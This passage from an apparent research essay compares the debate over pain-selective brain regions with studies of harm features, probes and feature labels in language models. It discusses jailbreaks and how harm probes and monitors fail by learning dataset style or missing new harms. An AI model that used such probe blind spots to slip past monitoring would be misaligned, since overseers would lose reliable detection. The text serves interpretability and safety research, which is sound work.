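Pain can also occur when much of the matrix is damaged. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost large parts of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides but still felt pain, and sometimes reacted to it excessively. One patient is limited evidence about healthy brains, because other regions may have compensated for the damage. Still, the case suggests that a lack of activity in these regions is poor evidence that somebody is not in pain. Salomons called using brain imaging to rule out pain in this way its most dangerous use.

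### One database, two conclusions

Lieberman and Eisenberger, two of the three researchers behind the rejection study, returned to the region in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* (2015). They accepted Poldrack's criticism of reverse inference and argued that earlier claims about the region had relied on forward inference. They used Neurosynth, which by then covered 10,903 studies, to calculate the reverse inference.

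Lieberman and Eisenberger chose 21 terms from four groups: pain, executive control, conflict between responses, and salience. In the forward direction, studies that used any of the 21 terms reported some activity in the region. In the reverse direction, only the pain terms were linked to most of the region. They then tested one term from each group at eight evenly spaced points. Activity was a statistically significant sign of "pain" at seven points and of "conflict" at one, but never of "executive" or "salience".

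Ten neuroscientists, among them Poldrack, Iannetti and Yarkoni, disputed this in a letter to the same journal. Wager, Atlas and colleagues, in *Pain in the ACC?*, took one of the seven points and found 647 studies in Neurosynth that reported activity within 8 millimetres of it. They read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 to see what each study was about. Only 12 percent were about pain, and half were about cognition. According to *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, 19 percent were about attention, 12 percent each about memory and emotion, and 8 percent about language.

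| | Lieberman and Eisenberger | Wager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a study's topic | Words used in the paper | A person's reading of the title and abstract |
| Prior probability of pain | 50 percent for every term | Its actual share of studies |
| Main measure | z-score | Probability of the topic, given activity |
| Result | "Pain" is significant at seven of eight points | 12 percent of studies are about pain |

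Much of the disagreement comes from the prior. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, Yarkoni (2015) looked up a point in the region where Neurosynth, using its default prior, gave "pain" a probability of 82 percent. That corresponds to a Bayes factor of 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, which is moderate evidence and twice the figure Poldrack found for Broca's area and language.

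Only 410 of the 10,903 studies, or 3.8 percent, counted as pain studies. Multiplying the prior odds by 4.6 gives a probability of about 15 percent, close to the 12 percent that Wager and colleagues found for a nearby point in the brain by reading abstracts. The two results are compatible because activity there makes a study several times more likely to be about pain, but it is still probably about something else. Lieberman and Eisenberger warned against reading 82 percent as the chance that an activation came from a pain study.

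Another complication is that the z-score measures how confident we can be that an association exists, so it grows with the number of studies as well as with the strength of the association. Four times as many studies roughly double the z-score when the strength is the same. Yarkoni compared using z-scores to judge which association is stronger with declaring a drug better than psychotherapy because a drug trial with 3,000 patients had a smaller p-value than a therapy trial with 100.

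This doesn't explain why "pain" scored higher than "executive", which had more studies (531), and Lieberman and Eisenberger reported that comparing their four terms by probability gave much the same result. It matters more for their other result, that "pain" had the highest z-score of several hundred terms at six of the eight points. When Yarkoni ranked terms by probability instead, other terms came first at most locations in the region. The top terms were "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned" at one location, and "dysregulation", "heat" and "happy faces" at another.

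Some of those terms are probably noise, since rare words give unstable estimates. Lieberman and Eisenberger preferred z-scores for this reason, but Yarkoni replied that a shortage of data is a reason to withhold judgement. He also compared pain with other topics, using only studies that mentioned one of the two. The region was more often active for pain than for emotion or touch, but he found no clear difference between pain and salience, fear or the control of bodily functions such as heart rate. These tests had little statistical power, so the question remains open.

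Lieberman and Eisenberger said in a reply that they had not been arguing about the size of effects, which Yarkoni quotes and disputes in *Still not selective*. But a region can be very reliably associated with pain and equally strongly associated with several other things, and few people would call such a region selective.

Yarkoni's most useful objection for the study of harm features is that pain experiments usually use stronger stimuli than emotion experiments. Researchers can easily cause real pain in a scanner, but the pictures they use to evoke fear or disgust are usually mild. Even if the region played the same part in pain and emotion, comparing strong pain with weak emotion would make it look like a pain region. Similarly, a test set that pairs extreme harmful prompts with bland instructions can make a feature look specific to harm when it isn't.

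Lieberman and Eisenberger's paper also weakened the case from 2003. They argued that many researchers had mislabelled a neighbouring motor area as the dorsal anterior cingulate, and Yarkoni admitted he had made that mistake in his first Neurosynth paper. He looked up the point where the rejection study had found the highest correlation with distress. The top terms were "SMA" (the supplementary motor area) and "motor", and "pain" had no significant association with activity there.

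Even the location of the response to rejection is uncertain. Lieberman and Eisenberger cited a meta-analysis of 33 rejection studies that found the most reliable response in the dorsal anterior cingulate. *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity* cites another meta-analysis that found activity in the insula and lower parts of the cingulate, but not in the dorsal part.

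Lieberman and Eisenberger suggested that the region monitors threats to survival, including hunger, thirst and breathlessness, which would account for rejection as well as pain. Wager and colleagues objected that a region with such a broad function is not selective for pain. They also thought it was a mistake to try to describe about 550 million neurons, only a small minority of which are related to pain, in one or two words.

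### Separate patterns in the same regions

A region's average activity can be identical in two conditions while the pattern within it differs. Suppose a region has four measuring points, and physical pain produces activity of (6, 2, 6, 2) while rejection produces (2, 6, 2, 6). The average is 4 for both, so an ordinary comparison would find complete overlap. But if we multiply the four values by 1, −1, 1 and −1 and add the results, pain scores 8 and rejection scores −8.

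Wager and colleagues had used this idea in 2013 to build what they called the neurologic pain signature. It consists of one weight for each small cube of tissue in the regions that Neurosynth associates with pain:

signature score = Σ (weight of cube *i*) × (activity in cube *i*)

According to *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, the signature distinguished pain from harmless warmth, the expectation of pain, the memory of pain, and distressing images related to rejection. Across four studies, it did this in 90 to 100 percent of the people tested. The signature's score followed how much a stimulus hurt more closely than how strong it was, and an opiate painkiller reduced the score substantially.

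The letter from Wager and colleagues also cites a 2014 study by Woo and others that found separate representations of physical pain and rejection within the dorsal anterior cingulate. The two experiences may therefore involve the same brain regions, as Eisenberger and colleagues had inferred, without the brain representing them in the same way.

Later tests suggest that the signature distinguishes pain from other unpleasant experiences by degree. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compared scans of people in pain with the pain signature and with similar signatures for rejection and negative emotion. The scans matched the pain signature 4 times more strongly than the rejection signature and 12 times more strongly than the negative emotion signature. The two weaker matches were still statistically significant, so the scans had something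 in common with all three signatures. The pain signature also doesn't capture everything about pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing pain signatures could not predict how much people grimaced.

Pattern analysis can provide evidence for shared representations as well as separate ones. In *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of either injuries to limbs or faces in pain. They note that overlapping activity cannot establish a shared representation, because arousal might produce the overlap. When they compared the detailed patterns of activity instead, they found a component common to both kinds of picture and others specific to each.

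The pain signature's original tests did not fully separate pain from salience. Warmth, anticipation, memories and pictures probably all grab less attention than a painful burn, so a pattern that tracked salience might have passed many of the same tests. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* (Horing et al., 2019) partly addressed this problem by matching painful and painless stimuli for salience. One area still responded more strongly to painful heat. It was the parietal operculum, a fold of cortex next to the insula that contains much of the secondary somatosensory area.

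"Preferred" is the right word, because the area may also respond to other things. *The Human Operculo-Insular Cortex Is Pain-Preferentially but Not Pain-Exclusively Activated* reached that conclusion about the same area and found no brain region that was active only for pain. In 2015, a group at Oxford claimed that the back of the insula was the brain's "ouch center", but later work found that it also responded to painless stimuli.

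### Applying the pain studies to harm features

A pooled harm direction can hide differences between harms, just as a regional average hides the difference between pain and rejection. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token, and requests for malware average (4, 9), racist posts (4, 2) and harmless requests (1, 5.5). If the two harms are equally common, the harmful texts average (4, 5.5), and subtracting the harmless average gives a difference of means of (3, 0). The two harms look identical along that direction, although the second number separates them easily. The common part is real, but a study that reported only the pooled direction would miss how differently the model represents the two harms.

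The decisive experiments on the pain matrix used stimuli that were salient but painless. The equivalent control for a harm feature is harmless text that readers rate as gripping as harmful text. This is a stricter control than ordinary instructions or even a harmless request on the same topic.

Salomons and colleagues used another design that could transfer well to language models. They kept the stimulus the same and removed the pain. Researchers could give the same harmful prompts to a model that refuses them and to a version trained never to refuse. If the feature is equally active in both, an upcoming refusal cannot explain the activity. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two versions otherwise match, and further training can change what a direction represents.

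A model may still represent harm even if one of its harm features is also active on eulogies and football reports. In the pain research, the pain matrix as a whole was not specific to pain, but a weighted pattern within it was much more specific, and so was one smaller area. Similarly, Schwarz found that a broad harm direction failed on matched requests, but new readouts from the same models succeeded.

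The fact that the pain interpretation failed does not prove the salience interpretation. Wager and colleagues pointed out that "salience" has several meanings, and Discover suggested that renaming the network the "salience matrix" would create other problems.

Language models can be measured much more precisely than brains, which weakens the analogy between them. A brain scan combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and the main experiments on pain had 13 students, two groups of 14 volunteers and two people with a rare mutation. Researchers who have a model's weights can record every unit's activity exactly, on as many texts as they like, and repeat a text with one word changed. They can also delete or amplify any unit and observe the effect. Salomons and colleagues wanted causal evidence of this kind, but for human pain they had to rely on evidence from animals, brain injuries and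 mutations. Researchers studying a language model therefore have less reason to stop at finding overlap than those studying the brain did.

Pain is easier to study than a model's representation of harm in one respect, though, because people can report whether they feel it. Salomons and colleagues could ask their volunteers whether the jabs hurt, and so learn when pain was absent. A label on a prompt shows only that somebody considers the text harmful, not how the model represents it. Researchers can ask the model whether the text is harmful, but its answer may not depend on the feature they are studying.

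## How much do different harms share inside a language model?

Different harms can share something inside a model in at least three senses. One feature may be active on all of them, the directions that separate each harm from harmless text may be similar, or a probe trained on some harms may also detect a harm left out of its training data. These are separate findings, because each can hold without the others.

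Suppose a toy model has three numbers per token. Harmless requests average (0, 0, 0), malware requests (1, 3, 0) and racist posts (1, 0, 3). The first number is active on both harms, so they share a feature, but their directions are very different. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine:

cosine of *a* and *b* = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For malware and racist posts it is 1/10, or 0.1.

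A probe that scores texts along the malware direction gives the average malware request 10, the average racist post 1 and the average harmless request 0. It ranks the racist post above the harmless request, so judged by ranking, it transfers from malware to racism. But an alarm threshold of 5, halfway between the malware and harmless averages, would miss the racist post.

### General features fed by specific ones

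Some of the most detailed evidence that one feature is active across harms comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues divided the model's activity into features using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. The method also estimates how strongly each feature affects later ones across prompts in general. They traced the connections of a general "harmful request" feature back to features for particular harms and forward to features that lead to refusal.

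When a user asks for instructions to make a bomb, for example, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these features activate "making a bomb" features, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The dangerous-weapon request features help to activate the general harmful-request features, which promote the word "I", which usually began Claude's refusals.

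Lindsey and colleagues also tested one of these links by intervention. They used a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase, and the model spelled the word out while its features for harmful requests and refusal were at most weakly active. To activate the harmful-request features at that point, the researchers had to raise a "make a bomb" feature to ten times its normal level. The specific feature can therefore activate the general ones, but the link may be weaker in ordinary use.

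The general features are narrower than the phrase "concept of harm" suggests, because they are typically active in conversations when a user makes a harmful or inappropriate request. The features for specific harms are mostly active in text like the pretraining data, such as web pages. The harms may therefore have in common that an assistant should not help with them. That would fit the suggestion by Lindsey and colleagues that later training connects separate categories of harm, and their finding that dictionaries of features built only from pretraining data contained very few refusal features.

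There is also more than one general feature. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features grouped loosely by meaning, which suggested a more complicated mechanism than a single yes-or-no classifier. For a particular prompt, the most influential feature can also be specific to one kind of harm. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a feature for sexual content had the most influence on a model's refusal of a prompt about hugging.

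### Fifty-five probes and one dimension

Evidence for similar directions comes from the 55 probes that Shah and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe's weights form a vector, which gives a direction. They used singular value decomposition to find how many dimensions they needed to describe all 55 directions. This method finds the line that accounts for as much of the vectors' total squared length as possible, then the next best line at right angles to it, and so on.

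In every layer except the second-to-last, a single line accounted for at least 95 percent of the total. If all the vectors had the same length and every pair had the same cosine, that cosine would be about 0.95. The probes for tax planning and racial hatred were nearly identical.

The ten highest-scoring words for the "weapon" probe in layer 16 and the ten for the "data theft" probe in layer 19 have nine words in common, including "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". The probes scored words in context, so several of these probably came from the same news text. Still, they give little reason to think the common direction represents harm.

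Apart from the direction they share, the differences between the 55 vectors may be mostly noise. Shah and colleagues clustered the vectors and checked whether the clusters matched CatQA's eleven categories, as they should if probes in the same category, such as racial hatred and religious intolerance, resembled each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the match averaged 0.0003 across layers and reached 0.07 in the best layer. Such a weak match is unsurprising with only ten harmful prompts per probe.

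The common direction does not contain all the information that the probes can use. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90 percent to 87 percent. The new probes also shared a common direction, roughly at right angles to the first, which accounted for at least 84 percent of their total squared length in every layer.

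A second direction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model represents harm along a single line. Many differences between the harmful and ordinary prompts would explain it, because a probe that loses one difference can use another.

### How the comparison set shapes the answer

To see what similar directions can mean, suppose that the average activation for each harm is the sum of a shared part *s* and a part of its own:

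activation for harm *i* = *s* + *cᵢ*

Assume that all the parts are at right angles to one another, that *s* has length 3 and that each *cᵢ* has length 1. If a researcher compares every harm with the same harmless texts, and those texts average zero, the direction for harm *i* is *s* + *cᵢ*. The cosine between any two harms is then

|*s*|² / (|*s*|² + |*c*|²) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

Now suppose that there are five harms and the researcher compares each with the average of the other four. The shared part *s* is on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. The direction for the first harm is

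*c*₁ − (*c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄ + *c*₅) / 4

Its squared length is 1 + 4/16, or 20/16. Its dot product with the direction for the second harm is −1/4 − 1/4 + 3/16, or −5/16, so the cosine is −5/20, or −0.25. The directions for the harms have gone from nearly identical to slightly opposed, although the model has not changed. The cosine is negative only because the average that the researcher subtracts from each harm includes the other harms. With *n* harms of this kind, the cosine is always −1/(*n* − 1).

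Both answers are correct, because comparing a harm with harmless text measures how it differs from that text, while comparing it with other harms measures how it differs from them. But we can't determine what *s* represents from the cosine of 0.9. It could represent harm, danger, or the phrasing of the prompts, if one team wrote all the harmful ones as questions beginning with "How can I".

The harmless texts alone can produce the similarity. Suppose the harms share nothing, so *s* is zero, but the harmless texts have a distinctive part *b* of length 3, perhaps because they are all instructions from one dataset. Subtracting their average gives *cᵢ* − *b* for every harm. Each direction contains the same −*b*, so the cosine is again 0.9.

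| What the harms share | Comparison set | Direction for harm *i* | Cosine between two harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, of length 3 | Harmless texts with nothing distinctive | *s* + *cᵢ* | 0.9 |
| Nothing | Harmless texts with a distinctive part *b*, of length 3 | *cᵢ* − *b* | 0.9 |
| *s*, of length 3 | The other four harms | *cᵢ* minus the average of the other *c*s | −0.25 |

Shah and colleagues took their harmful prompts from CatQA and the ordinary instructions for comparison from Alpaca, a public collection. Anything that distinguishes CatQA from Alpaca is therefore common to all 55 comparisons, even if it is unrelated to harm. A probe can use these differences even if its weights don't point exactly along the difference of means.

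Their measure of dimension also keeps the part that all 55 vectors share. They looked for the best line without first subtracting the vectors' average, so a large shared component of any origin would dominate the result. Subtracting the average would have removed it, as comparing harms with one another does.

A simple control would be to write 55 sets of harmless questions in the style of CatQA, on topics such as beekeeping and chess, and train a probe for each against Alpaca. If those probes also fell along almost one line, we could conclude little about harm from the original result.

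### Probes that learn the dataset

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes of this kind learn the style of a dataset. They trained probes to separate well-known sets of harmful prompts from Alpaca and a similar collection called Dolly. The probes were at least 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent, mostly above 95, so similar accuracy was usually possible without the model's activations.

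Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the prompts in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent of those tested as harmless. The probes appear to have learned the form of the harmful prompts as well as their content.

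The replacement text was sometimes strange. GPT-4o had instructions to use words that sounded like the originals, with "lauder clothes" as an example substitute for "launder money". A model might well represent such a phrase much like the original. Rephrasing may also have made the prompts more like Alpaca, so the recovery may not come only from removing a harmful style. Even so, the experiment shows that near-perfect accuracy against Alpaca is poor evidence that a probe has found harm.

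With a better comparison set, probes detect something beyond vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. Probes in four model families ranked an unsafe prompt above a safe one 88 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best text-only classifier. On prompts written by other authors, the probes scored 67 to 84 percent and still beat the text classifier's 64 percent in every family, though by only three points in the weakest.

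### What is left after subtracting general harm

Park and colleagues match each kind of harm with its own harmless prompts, which avoids much of the trouble with using one harmless set for every harm. The topic largely cancels, along with anything peculiar to Alpaca. What the harms share can still include refusal and, in the looser pairs, emotional tone or danger.

Park and colleagues' harm vectors also depend on where they read the activations. They chose the last token of the instruction because of an earlier result by Zhao, Huang and colleagues in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) casts some doubt on this choice. It examines a harm direction read at the same position, and its results from 71 training runs were consistent with the readings depending on which token came last. This is probably less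 of a problem for Park and colleagues. In all eleven pairs they print, both prompts end with the same punctuation mark, so the last token is likely to be the same too.

Park and colleagues wanted to know what a category's harm vector contains besides general harm. They therefore removed the part of each category vector *v* that lies along the general harm vector:

remainder = *v* − (*v* · *ĝ*) *ĝ*

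Here *ĝ* is the general harm vector scaled to length 1. For example, if the general vector points along (1, 0) and the vector for adult content is (4, 3), the part along the general vector is (4, 0), and subtracting that leaves (0, 3). This remainder is orthogonal (at right angles) to the general vector. The researchers repeated the subtraction for every layer.

In the model with *s* and *cᵢ*, this subtraction is another way of comparing each harm with the others. A vector pooled evenly over all the harms is *s* plus the average of the *c*s. Removing it from *s* + *cᵢ* leaves *cᵢ* minus that average, which points in the same direction as the comparison with the other harms. With eleven harms, the cosine between two remainders would be −0.1, even if the original vectors had a cosine of 0.9. Park and colleagues do not report the cosines between their eleven original vectors, so we can't tell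 how similar the harms look under their matched comparison.

They tested the remainders by steering Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each model whether each of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions could cause harm. The right answer was "No". Then they added a category's remainder to the activations for the instruction and counted how often the answer changed to "Certainly".

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, including malware and fraud, had little or none. The ranking of the eleven categories was very similar across models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one model. But Park and colleagues used the same categories and built the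 pairs the same way for all three models, so some of the agreement could come from the prompts.

Park and colleagues conclude that some remainders carry harmfulness beyond the meaning of the category. This is possible, but the category's meaning alone could also explain their results. Their sample pair for adult content contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, so the remainder should contain sexual explicitness. If steering makes the model represent an innocent instruction as sexually explicit, the model could then classify it as harmful by its usual process, even if the remainder itself carries no harmfulness.

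The effects on refusal were less consistent. Rankings of the categories by how often their remainders caused refusals correlated at 0.59 to 0.80 between models. In Qwen, the remainder for hate raised judgements of harm by 61 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1 percent of cases, while the remainder for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5 points and caused refusals in 7 percent. A harm can therefore have separate effects on judgements of harm and on refusals, at least when researchers change the activations artificially.

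### How an orthogonal remainder becomes general harm

Park and colleagues also found that most remainders increased general harm in later layers. They added a remainder at one layer, at the last token of a harmless instruction, and measured the cosine between each later layer's activation and its general harm vector. The cosine usually increased more than the average increase from five random directions that were also orthogonal to general harm. The increase tended to be largest when they added the remainder in the middle or later layers.

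This can happen even after general harm is removed from the remainder, because the removal makes the two orthogonal at only one layer. Later layers combine the numbers they receive and can turn activity along one direction into activity along another.

Suppose that the first of two numbers is general harm and the second is sexual content. The next layer leaves the second number unchanged and computes

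new first number = old first number + 0.5 × old second number

A harmless prompt at (0, 0) stays at (0, 0). If we add the remainder (0, 2), general harm is still zero in the current layer, but the next layer turns (0, 2) into (1, 2). This would have the same structure as the connections that Lindsey and colleagues found, where specific features feed general ones. However, the results that Park and colleagues emphasise come from steering with a vector 60 percent as long as the activation, and such a large change may produce effects that do not occur naturally. Weaker steering produced smaller increases.

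So subtracting a general direction at one layer does not cleanly divide a harm's representation into general and specific parts, because the model can use the supposedly specific part to compute the general part at a later layer. The amount that two harms share can also change from layer to layer, as when separate early representations feed into a common later one.

### Harms that appear at different depths

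Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured how early different harms become visible in a model's layers. They calculated one harm direction for each layer by taking the difference of means and correcting for variation among prompts with the same label. For each prompt, they then recorded the onset layer, the first layer in which the prompt's activity along the harm direction passed a preset threshold. The two models below have 32 layers each.

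| Kind of harm | Onset layer in Llama 3.1 8B | Onset layer in OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 |

The harms rank in the same order in both models, with stereotypes far below the rest. Activity along the harm direction also rises less steadily for stereotypes. In Llama, it increased in 81 percent of the steps from one layer to the next for violence, but in only 58 percent for stereotypes, not much more than the 49 percent for harmless prompts.

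These figures show the layer at which each harm becomes visible along one pooled direction, which may be later than the layer at which the model first represents it. Llama might represent stereotypes clearly in layer 10 along some other direction, and Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that a single direction is not enough for such harms. The order could also reflect vocabulary, since a model can detect a word like "stab" in early layers but has to process a whole sentence to detect a stereotype.

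Another of their results supports this suspicion. In Llama, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) had the earliest onset of all, at layer 7.4, compared with 14.2 for direct harmful requests. Mohammad and Bayazıt say that jailbreaks conceal their intent and reveal it gradually, so we would expect a late onset. The early onset makes more sense if the direction also responds to the unusual format of jailbreaks.

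They report that the harm directions were very stable, with cosines above 0.97 between versions calculated from different random parts of their data. This shows that they had enough prompts to estimate the directions precisely, but the directions could still represent something other than harm, because every part of the data has the same sources and quirks.

### Does a harm detector work on new harms?

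Transfer is the most important sense of "shared" for a company with a monitor, because attackers will not limit themselves to the harms in the monitor's training data. Shah and colleagues tested their probes on new data by combining all 55 into one detector, which flagged a prompt if any probe did. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, another standard test set, and the harmless ones were school mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 65 percent across the layers, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

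That is a poor result, especially as mathematics problems should be easy to distinguish from crime. But the result varied a lot by layer. The detector flagged most HarmBench prompts in the middle layers and missed more in the earliest and latest ones. Because the 55 probes already covered a wide range of harms, the test mainly measured whether they worked on new prompts from a new source, rather than on a kind of harm they had not covered.

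Wang and colleagues found a sharper drop. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate Alpaca prompts from one set of harmful prompts, and it flagged only 29 percent of the prompts in HarmBench. A probe trained with a different harmful set flagged 7.5 percent. Yet when they asked the same model whether prompts were safe, it classified 99.5 percent of HarmBench correctly. The model could evidently recognise these harms, so the failure was in what the probes had learned.

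These percentages depend on a fixed threshold, so some probes might still have ranked the new harmful prompts above harmless ones, like the malware probe that gave racist posts a score of 1. Mohammad and Bayazıt got better results with a classifier that used a prompt's whole path through the layers. They trained it on one safety dataset and tested it on HarmBench. In Llama, it scored 85 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed harms with false alarms, down from 98 with a broader training set.

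Two other studies did separate kinds of harm, but they tested changes to a model's behaviour instead of detection. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, calculated steering directions from cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity and applied them to the other domains. Two common steering methods showed limited transfer, and training them on one domain sometimes made the model less safe in general. This is weak evidence that the harms are separate, because the same methods barely worked in the main comparison either, where one common jailbreak succeeded 41 percent of the time with or without them. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, got strong transfer from deleting weights, whichever kind of harm they used to find the weights.

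One could test transfer directly by training a probe on ten of CatQA's categories and testing it on the eleventh. If the harms share a part *s* of length 3, the probe should transfer very well. Its direction would be *s* plus the average of the ten training harms' *c*s. Along that direction, the eleventh harm scores 9, the ten training harms score 9.1, and plain harmless text scores 0.

But the test could also succeed when the harms share nothing. Suppose that *s* is zero and the harmless texts have a distinctive part *b* of length 3. The direction is then the average of the ten *c*s, minus *b*. The harmless texts score −9 along this direction and the eleventh harm scores 0, so the probe separates them perfectly, but only by detecting *b* in the harmless texts. Harmless texts from another source, without *b*, would also score 0, and the probe could not separate them from the eleventh harm.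 A convincing test therefore has to use new harmless texts as well as a new harm.

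## How often do harm features respond when nothing harmful is present?

A feature that represents harm should be inactive on harmless text. Researchers can check this by counting how often the feature responds to harmless texts. Wang and colleagues' probes and Schwarz's broad harm direction both did badly on such checks. Researchers usually label the units of a sparse autoencoder without doing this count.

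### How a unit gets its label

To label a unit, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and record the unit's activity on each token. They then collect texts that activate it, often the ones that do so most strongly, and a person or a language model writes a phrase that describes them. Templeton and colleagues, for example, illustrated each feature with texts from the 20 inputs that activated it most strongly.

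An autoencoder can have millions of units, so language models write most of the labels and help grade them. The grading model reads a unit's label and predicts how active the unit will be on other texts. The unit's "interpretability score" is the correlation between those predictions and its actual activity. Sharkey and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis to be tested in a separate step.

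A feature's strongest activations are a poor sample for measuring how often it responds to harmless text. Suppose researchers run 100,000 texts through a model, 100 of them harmful, and a feature is active on 90 of the harmful texts and 900 of the harmless ones. If the 20 texts that activate it most strongly are all harmful, researchers who look only at those will label it "harmful requests", even though most of the texts that activate it are harmless.

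| What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful texts among the 20 strongest activations | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Harmful texts among all activations | 90 of 990 (9%) |
| Harmful texts on which the unit is active (sensitivity) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Harmless texts on which the unit is inactive (specificity) | 99,000 of 99,900 (99.1%) |

All four figures describe the same unit, but the label depends only on the top 20 texts. Those are 2 percent of the texts that activate the unit, and they may not be typical of the rest.

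### Anthropic's checks in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, as Templeton and colleagues recount, Anthropic's researchers tested feature labels in a one-layer model. They concentrated on features that matched a fixed set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. A program can recognise those tokens, so the researchers could calculate how likely they were, relative to all other tokens, at a given level of feature activity. Harm features can't be tested this way because nobody can write a fixed list of tokens for harm.

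"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) used Claude 3 Opus to grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features in Claude 3 Sonnet, from 0 for text unrelated to the feature's label to 3 for text the label describes cleanly. The strongest activations fit the labels very well, but weaker ones fit less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

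Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, and warned that the four were not representative. They also graded randomly chosen features and found them more specific than individual neurons. But neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a feature can be more specific than a neuron without being very specific.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" calls a feature specific if the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. In the invented example, the 9 percent figure measures this, not the 99.1 percent figure. The paper tested specificity only on texts where a feature was active, so the test could not show how often the feature stays inactive on unrelated text. The paper reports that sensitivity was harder to measure, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, it confirmed that the Golden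 Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

The tests of a "code error" feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* are a good model for testing harm features. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, so it might have represented Python bugs, typos or code errors in general. The researchers found that it also responded to similar bugs in other programming languages, but not to typos in English prose. They used only a few examples, but chose them to distinguish between these possibilities.

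The evidence for their harm features was thinner, consisting of top examples and steering. Even some of the top examples were harmless. The top examples for a "scam emails" feature include people discussing suspicious messages as well as the messages themselves, and those for a "developing biological weapons" feature include what look like warnings about the threat. These features seem to respond to harm as a topic, which also appears in news reports and police training manuals.

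*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. It points out that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already addressed this kind of worry. They did not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they said that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most.

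One solution, raised in the discussion below the critique, is to ignore a feature unless it reaches about half its maximum activity. Suppose this leaves 60 harmful and 20 harmless texts flagged in the invented example. The share of flagged texts that are harmful rises from 9 to 75 percent, but the feature now misses 40 of the 100 harmful texts instead of 10. Those 40 may be the most important ones for a monitor to catch. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest examples for hatred-related features were often blatant, while weaker activations sometimes corresponded to subtler discrimination.

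### Coffee, coffins and cameras

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested whether features' labels match what the features do. They used public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of its 32 layers, with 32,768 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels. For selected features, the researchers compared the label with the words that activated the feature and with the effect of steering it.

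Some units did well. One in layer 18, with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Units for regret and for lists also behaved as their labels suggested. Others did not:

| Label | Activity | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | Active on "coffin" as well as "coffee" | Suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" |
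| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Also active on exposure in photography | Suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a text about camera settings |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Active on "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone | No comparable test |
| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | Active on "Racing Pigeon" | Amplifying it changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin |

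In the coffin and photography cases, the effects of steering matched the unit's activity but not its label. The units may therefore be consistent but mislabelled. The coffin unit apparently tracks the letters "coff". A harm feature could be mislabelled in the same way. If a unit tracked the word "kill" and its strongest examples were all about murder, a labeller would probably call it "violence", although it would also respond to a programmer who wanted to kill a process.

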